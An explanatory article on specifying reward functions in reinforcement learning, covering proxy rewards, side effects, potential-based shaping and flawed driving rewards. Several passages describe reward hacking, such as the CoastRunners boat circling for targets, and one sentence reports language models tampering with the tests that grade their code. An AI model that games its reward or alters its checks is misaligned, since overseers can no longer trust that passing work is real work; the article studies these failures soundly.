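# Specifying reward functions and handling uncertainty about them

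## What a reward function is and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number assigned by a rule, the reward function, to each thing the agent does or brings about. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the function scores highly, so if the function is wrong, the agent learns the wrong aims, and more training does not correct them. Since the late 1990s, researchers have looked for better ways to obtain reward functions and ways to limit the damage when one is wrong.

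### A small gridworld

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, and a toy example can show its parts. A robot moves on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left and should reach a charger at the bottom right. A vase stands in the square between them and breaks if the robot drives through it.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. The actions are up, down, left and right. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. On this floor every move succeeds, so those probabilities are all 0 or 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. The reward function scores each step, say −1 for every move and an extra +10 for reaching the charger,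 where the run ends. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a path, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Driving through the vase takes two moves and has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, while the detour along the top row takes four moves and has a return of 3.85.

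The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to those of the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. From the start, "right" leads to the vase's square, where the best continuation is worth 9, so its Q-value is 7.1. "Up" leads to a square worth 5.39, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 5.39 = 3.85. An agent that has its Q-values can act without further planning by taking the action with the largest one.

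Designers often build a reward as a weighted sum of measured features, which is called a linear reward. In the gridworld, the three features are making a move, reaching the charger and breaking the vase. A policy's feature counts are the expected discounted totals of these features, and its expected return is the weighted sum of those counts.

| Route | Moves | Charger reached | Vase broken | Return with weights −1, 10, 0 | Return with weights −1, 10, −8 |
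|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| Along the top row | 3.44 | 0.73 | 0 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

The counts depend only on the policy and the environment, and the weights contain all the information about what somebody wants. Much of the theory of learning rewards relies on this separation.

### The true reward and the proxy

Suppose the robot's owner would subtract 8 points for a broken vase but wrote a reward function that leaves vases out. The function that includes the −8 is the true reward, which scores outcomes as the owner intends. The function the owner wrote is a proxy reward, and it is the only one the robot has. In the gridworld, any owner who would subtract more than 3.25 points for the vase would want the detour, but the robot takes the short route regardless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) frames the problem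 this way, with a fallible designer who picks a proxy that works in the situations the designer has in mind. Whether people have a single true reward is in dispute; *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which separated two ways an objective can be wrong. One is the negative side effect. The designer rewards a task and leaves out the rest of the environment, which in effect gives the rest a weight of zero. An agent will then do great damage for a tiny gain, as when the robot breaks a vase to save two moves. A penalty for breaking vases fixes this one case, but a real room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything that should stay as it is. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be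 bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test environment modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with a reward only for reaching the goal.

The other is reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new messes to clean. If the designer has noticed that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach example is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops doing so once someone optimises it hard.

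The standard real example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People who play the game try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a hint about how to do the task, which the agent ended up pursuing instead of the task itself. Language models now do something similar when they tamper with the tests that grade their code.

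The two failures overlap, since one could also describe the boat's reward as missing a term for finishing. The distinction still helps designers choose a remedy. With a side effect, the agent completes the task but damages something else, so the designer looks for a missing term or a general way to limit disruption. With a hack, the agent can score well on the measured term without doing the task, so adding other terms may change little.

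Formal definitions tend to drop the distinction. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, so that switching policies could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The vase example also meets this definition. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it misses some differences in true reward but never reverses the order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

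Omissions of this kind can stop being harmless when the agent has more policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one is indifferent between all policies. This is because, as the table shows, expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Randomising lets an agent adjust those frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless either condition holds, some small adjustment raises expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

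The definition is strict because it depends on whether a bad step exists, not on whether training would ever take it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a looser test that is closer to what an engineer would worry about. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than a base policy achieves, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

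### Goals that no reward can express

So far we have treated the problem as a gap between the written reward and the true one, which assumes that some reward function would be right. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis: whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

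Without further conditions, this is false for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal. They proved that for some tasks in some environments, no such Markov reward exists. Their simplest example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states record only position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. A policy is optimal when it takes a best action in every state. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square, so zigzagging between them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

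*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained such a task. The original theorem proves only that some do, and an environment with a single state is an exception. Still, inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. They also gave an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

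An exact boundary came from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, a history being a finite sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for expected utility:

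- Completeness: the preference ranks any two distributions, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: the preference contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor for that step, called the discount.

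Some ordinary goals break an axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the axioms exclude a person who finds two goods incomparable rather than equal. "Deliver as much as possible, provided average damage stays under a limit" can violate independence and continuity. According to Bowling and colleagues, penalizing the variance of results violates the fifth axiom, as do tasks in which the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in others. Adding information to the state often fixes violations of the fifth axiom. For example, if the state records the robot's last move, a reward for repeating it expresses "always move in the same direction." These violations don't explain the boat's behavior, because a reward for finishing the race quickly is easy to express, and the agent was learning from a different one.

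### Fallible people and two kinds of uncertainty

When nobody can write the reward down, it can be inferred from what people do, but people make mistakes. The usual model of a fallible person is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

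There are two main arguments for this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the model that assumes least, because it is the most random of all the ways to choose that reach a given average reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) starts from the requirement that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. With three or more options, differences add along a chain of comparisons while odds multiply, so the odds must be an exponential function of the difference, since only exponentials turn sums into products.

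That requirement is also the rule's weak point. If two options are worth 1 and 0 at β = 1, adding an exact copy of the worse one lowers the chance of picking the better one from 73% to 58%, even though the copy offers nothing new. Pitis accepts that the requirement fails for similar or redundant actions, and proposes it as a standard for artificial agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

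A person's choice is therefore imperfect evidence about the reward, and it leaves epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that the right evidence would reduce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that encounters lava after its designer tested it only on grass and dirt. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so neither the designer nor the robot can tell from the tests which reward is right. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, is randomness in the world. In one of the gridworlds that Abel and colleagues used, a move goes sideways with probability 0.35, so even an agent that knows this figure exactly cannot be sure where its next step will land. Expected return already averages over aleatoric uncertainty, but an ordinary agent doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty about the reward, because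 it treats its one reward function as certain.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of each candidate reward:

P(reward | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to its owner valuing the vase at 8 points and 50% to the owner not caring about it. The robot then sees the owner take the detour. If the owner is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, they would take the detour with a probability of about 99% if they care about the vase and 4% if they don't, so the robot's probability that the owner cares rises from 50% to 96%.

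The arithmetic is easy here because there are two candidate rewards, two routes and a known β. Outside a toy example, someone has to decide whether to write the reward by hand or infer it from people's demonstrations and comparisons. They also have to decide what the agent should do when that reward may be wrong.

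## Reward shaping and when it leaves the goal unchanged

A hand-written reward can be right but hard to learn from. A robot rewarded only for reaching a charger at the far end of a building starts out moving at random and gets no reward to learn from until it happens to reach the charger. Reward shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, adds smaller rewards along the way. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, later for approaching the slippers, and so on until it brings them.

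The added rewards can lead the agent away from the original goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on half of each circle. Parr describes a similar failure in which a football robot, rewarded for getting the ball, vibrates against it to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score. Both are cases of reward hacking in which the original reward was sound and the added reward caused the problem.

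### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how good the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. To see why this is safe, take a path through the states s0, s1, s2 and s3 and discount each added reward by the step at which it arrives:

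- First move: γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)
- Second move: γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)
- Third move: γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2)

In the sum, γΦ(s1) and γ²Φ(s2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0). Similarly, a path of N moves leaves γᴺΦ(sN) − Φ(s0). If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the γᴺ term shrinks to zero. If the path ends in a state whose potential is zero, that term is zero. Either way, the added rewards total −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from s0 by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

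The same result holds for Q-values. Klassen (2016) goes through the 1999 paper's proof in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranges the result into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Each action's new Q-value is its old one minus Φ(s). Since this subtracts the same number from every action in a state, the best action does not change. Without discounting, the proof also requires a final state with zero potential that every policy eventually reaches.

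The example of the robot and the vase shows the difference between a potential and a naive bonus. Suppose the owner adds to the written reward a bonus of 6 for every move that brings the robot closer to the charger. The robot can then shuttle between its starting square and the square with the vase, collecting 6 on every other move. The bonuses total 6 / (1 − 0.81) = 31.58 and the moves subtract 10, so shuttling forever returns 21.58, more than either route to the charger.

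The corresponding potential is −6 times the number of moves left to the charger, so it is −12 at the start, −6 at the vase and 0 at the charger. Moving forward from the start gives 0.9 × (−6) + 12 = 6.6, and moving back again gives 0.9 × (−12) + 6 = −4.8. A round trip therefore gives 6.6 − 0.9 × 4.8 = 2.28, and endless round trips give 2.28 / (1 − 0.81) = 12. Going straight to the charger also gives 6.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 12.

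| Path from the start | Written reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase to the charger | 7.1 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Along the top row to the charger | 3.85 | 18.49 | 15.85 |
| Back and forth forever | −10 | 21.58 | 2 |

A loop can thus earn some shaping reward, as the 2.28 shows. Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects the common statement that cycles earn nothing in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Under the theorem, an agent cannot raise its total shaping reward by looping, because every other path from the same start earns just as much.

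Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared a naive shaping bonus with a potential-based one on small navigation tasks in which an agent must find the single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. Both bonuses used the straight-line distance to the goal, but the naive one rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. The agent learned the task in none of 20 runs with the naive bonus and in 17 of 20 with the potential-based bonus. Episodes that ran out of time collected about 11 points of shaping reward with the naive bonus, compared with 2 to 2.5 with the potential-based one.

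### Why no other bonus is safe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it changes the optimal policy. One way to see this is to compare routes with the same start, the same end and the same number of moves. A potential always gives such routes equal shaping totals, but any other bonus on transitions gives some pair of them unequal totals. If the original reward favours the route with the lower shaping total by less than the difference between the totals, that route is optimal under the original reward, but the shaped agent takes the other one.

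The converse applies only to rewards added to single transitions, and it sets aside multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which is harmless. Most importantly, it assumes the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or its original reward. According to the abstract, other changes may go wrong "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A designer who knows the task has more options. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for moving closer to the charger is not potential-based, but it would leave the vase robot's choice of route unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns against reading the converse as a ban on every other kind of shaping.

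*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and colleagues, characterised the full set of changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. These changes also create ambiguity for anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour, since optimal behaviour looks the same before and after.

### How shaping helps

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit must be that the agent finds that policy faster. The ideal potential is V\*, the expected return from each state under the best policy. With V\* as the potential in the vase gridworld, moving right from the start earns −1 + 0.9 × 9 − 7.1 = 0, and moving up earns −1 + 0.9 × 5.39 − 7.1 = −3.25. Every optimal action earns an immediate reward of zero and every mistake earns a negative one, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

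V\* isn't known before an agent is trained, so Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates of it as potentials. According to Klassen, they used a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. A move towards the goal therefore made about 0.8 squares of progress, so they used the potential −d / 0.8, where d is the distance to the goal. They compared it with no shaping and with a potential half as large. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which made five subgoals. The potential was then −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar credit Ng and colleagues with observing that shaping can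 help even when the potential is far from V\*.

An exact account of the effect came four years later. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that keep a table of estimated Q-values. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. After each move, Q-learning shifts the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction of an error: the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old estimate. For the shaped agent the error is

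r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and for the agent with the higher starting values it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amount and stay exactly Φ(s) apart. An agent that picks actions by the differences between Q-values, as nearly all do, will therefore behave identically in both cases.

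A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state. It directs early exploration, and the agent's experience gradually corrects it. Wiewiora concluded that a designer who stores values in a table might as well initialize it with these guesses instead of adding rewards. Shaping remains useful when a neural network estimates the values, because there is no table to fill in, though Bahrpeyma cautions that shaping and initialization may not be exactly equivalent in that case.

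A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need a time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. Even V\* can fail as a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used it on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned fast, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. When Q-values start at 1, every action looks worse than the untried ones once the agent has tried it, so the agent has to try them all, some several times. When they start at −1, the first action the agent tries may look better than the untried ones even if it is a mistake, so the agent repeats it.

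Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the run. By the theorem, this should not change the optimal policy, but it changes how the shaping rewards compare with the starting values. On a gridworld with reward only at the goal, the agents converged within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting values. Adding a constant also helped a neural-network agent on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

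### Where a run ends

The cancelling argument leaves one term, γᴺΦ(sN), which can change the agent's preferences when runs end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering one earns 0 and entering the other earns 100, so the agent should choose the latter. Suppose the designer gives the worthless state a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10. Up to a term that is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The agent keeps the potential it gained on entering because it never has to leave the final state.

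Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if a time limit cut it off there. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. This restores the guarantee, but it can mislead an agent that is still learning. In one of Müller and Kudenko's gridworlds, the shifted potentials were large negative numbers, so the jump to zero at the time limit gave the agent a large reward. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to the square where an earlier run had been cut off.

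Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured a more dangerous version of the effect. Their potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, which included lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Over a whole run, dying and reaching the goal give the same total shaping reward, so lava is never the optimal choice. Yet during the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping. In a simulator these deaths waste time, but a real robot could be destroyed before it learns to avoid the lava.

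### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Designers often want to give advice about actions as well as states. They can do this by defining a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action and adding γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the reward. The learned Q-values then equal the original ones minus Φ(s, a), which can change how actions rank because Φ differs between them. If Φ is 5 for "right" and 0 for "up" at the start of the vase gridworld, the learned value of "right" is 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 and that of "up" is still 3.85, so the agent would go up even though "right" is better. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

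Later attempts to turn any bonus into a potential have had problems. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed that one such conversion can alter the optimal policy, and proposed fading the added reward to zero by the end of training. The 2025 paper's method targets bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, which encourage exploration but can permanently distract the agent. It uses the agent's current value estimates to correct the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. Bahrpeyma reports that this kept the benefit of such bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than unshaped exploration. The guarantee that the method preserves the optimal policy assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

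Potentials can also change during training, as they must if the designer wants to improve them along the way. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. The amount added on arriving in a state still equals the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s0, t0). This holds even if the potential never stabilises, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials. Wiewiora's equivalence fails, however, because no choice of starting values can account for later changes in the potential.

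Many modern agents store past moves and learn from them repeatedly, which complicates the timing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Recomputing both potentials with the current potential function gives a valid potential-based reward, although the agent then faces a series of slightly different learning problems. Recomputing only the arrival state's potential leaves terms that no longer cancel, so the guarantee no longer holds.

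### Learned and generated potentials

Much recent work tries to avoid writing potentials by hand. The agent's own value estimates are a natural source of potentials, but using them helped in some environments and made learning worse in others, according to a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues that Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) builds a potential from a learned measure of how similar two states are in their rewards and in the states that follow.

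Large language models are another source of shaping advice. Their advice is unreliable, which makes the potential form attractive, because a wrong potential can waste training time but cannot change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to judge how close a state is to the goal, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving the potential throughout training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) derives potentials from a language model's feedback, and describes the guarantee as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". Its pilot experiment ran without the shaping, so it does not test whether this feedback speeds up learning.

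Many machine-written rewards do not use potentials. The rewards that a language model generated for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) include terms such as penalties for standing still, and the paper says they are not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. It considers a bonus given once for reaching a milestone less risky than one given at every step, because a repeated bonus can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task. But a one-time bonus can also change which path is best.

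In navigation, the quality of the potential matters a lot. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on straight-line distance, which often points into the lava on their lava task, with potentials based on the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Agents on that task ended with a success rate of 93% with the shortest-path potential, 76% without shaping, and 61% with the straight-line potential. Each figure averages only ten runs, and the shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely significant, though it was clearer in a repeat with a narrower field of view. But on the wall task with the narrow view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten unshaped runs did. The agents got stuck in loops, and the researchers could not find the cause.

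### A wrong reward stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy for the original reward unchanged, whether or not that reward is the true one. In the vase gridworld, the short route beats the detour by 3.25 points both before and after shaping. No potential can change that difference, even one that gives the vase's square a very low score, because the agent recovers on leaving the square what it lost on entering. The same holds for the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting targets. A potential based on progress round the track might have led it to the finish line more often early in training, but circling remains the optimal policy if it earns the most points in the long run. Müller and Kudenko make the related point that in tasks with several possible endings, the incentive to end at the goal rather than elsewhere has to come from the original reward.

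To correct a wrong reward, a designer needs to change the ranking of policies, for example by adding a penalty for breaking the vase. Shaping can hide the need for this, because the theorem does not determine which policy the agent has reached when training stops. A potential that favours the top row could lead a half-trained robot to take the detour, and the owner might think the problem solved. With further training, the robot would learn the actual returns and go back to driving through the vase.

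## Rewards written by people, programs and language models

Shaping doesn't change the original reward, so someone still has to write it. The oldest method is the weighted sum, in which a designer picks measurable terms, such as distance travelled and damage done, and gives each a weight. A checker is a program that tests the finished result, for example by running unit tests on code, and gives a reward if it passes. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and a language model grades the answer on each one. A language model can also write the reward code, usually as a weighted sum, and revise it after agents have trained on it.

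| Kind of reward | Purpose | What people supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Trade off several aims, with feedback at every step | Terms and weights | The weights rank outcomes wrongly |
| Checker | Score results without human judgement | A test or a known answer | Bad results pass the test |
| Rubric | Score open-ended answers that no program can check | Criteria, weights and a grading model | The grader credits criteria the answer does not meet, or the list is incomplete |
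| Generated code | Save experts the work of writing and tuning | A task description and a measure of success | The agent succeeds in an unwanted way |

### Weighted sums and the price of a crash

A weighted sum sets how much each thing it measures counts relative to the others, and the weights can be badly wrong without looking wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. It compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher, although one of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards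 don't apply.

One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use:

reward = 1 × progress in metres + 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the other lane

Damage and the two overlaps range from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of one kilometre, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that wrecks the car in the other lane.

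| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Other lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives safely | 1000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for moving it a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty would have to exceed 501 points just for staying parked to score higher than a guaranteed crash. Real driving can end in either arrival or a crash, so it calls for a much larger penalty, about a million points if the car should stay parked whenever the chance of a crash is above one in a thousand.

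Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to the two rewards that had ranked the parked car higher. The stricter one still ranked driving above parking when the car had about one collision per kilometre. They roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a heavy penalty never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods leave the true reward unchanged.

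They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded or penalised ways of driving rather than results. One penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely, and none of the eight separated these rewards and penalties from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

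### Trial and error

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the terms or weights until the behaviour looked satisfactory. This seems to be normal practice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

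Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities, had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and were mostly PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

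A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate, and 53% of the final rewards made the wrong policy optimal for at least some placements of the food and water. 83% of the rewards were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. This supports treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in familiar situations, rather than a full specification.

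One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they judged best, and −1 for being both, which they judged worst. They gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Most participants (83%) chose rewards in this way, by rating how good each state was, and only 30% remarked that the agent adds up the rewards over time.

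Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because a single algorithm is enough to fail it, but simulations without participants support the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores on the task. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07). With one reward, agents were free of hunger for about 94,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

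### When the best reward differs from the goal

If a reward's usefulness depends on the learner, the best reward for a particular learner may not be the designer's own objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated this as the optimal reward problem. Let F be a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history by the designer's standards. For an agent A and a range of environments, the optimal reward is

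r\* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when A learns from r in an environment drawn at random. A reward that simply pays out fitness is among the candidates, so r\* can never do worse than it. For a limited agent, r\* may do better.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid with two boxes, and its fitness is the amount of food it eats. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the very next step. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten and a penalty of 0.05 for a hungry step, reduced to 0.01 if a box had just been opened. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while they were empty, so they were ready when the food arrived.

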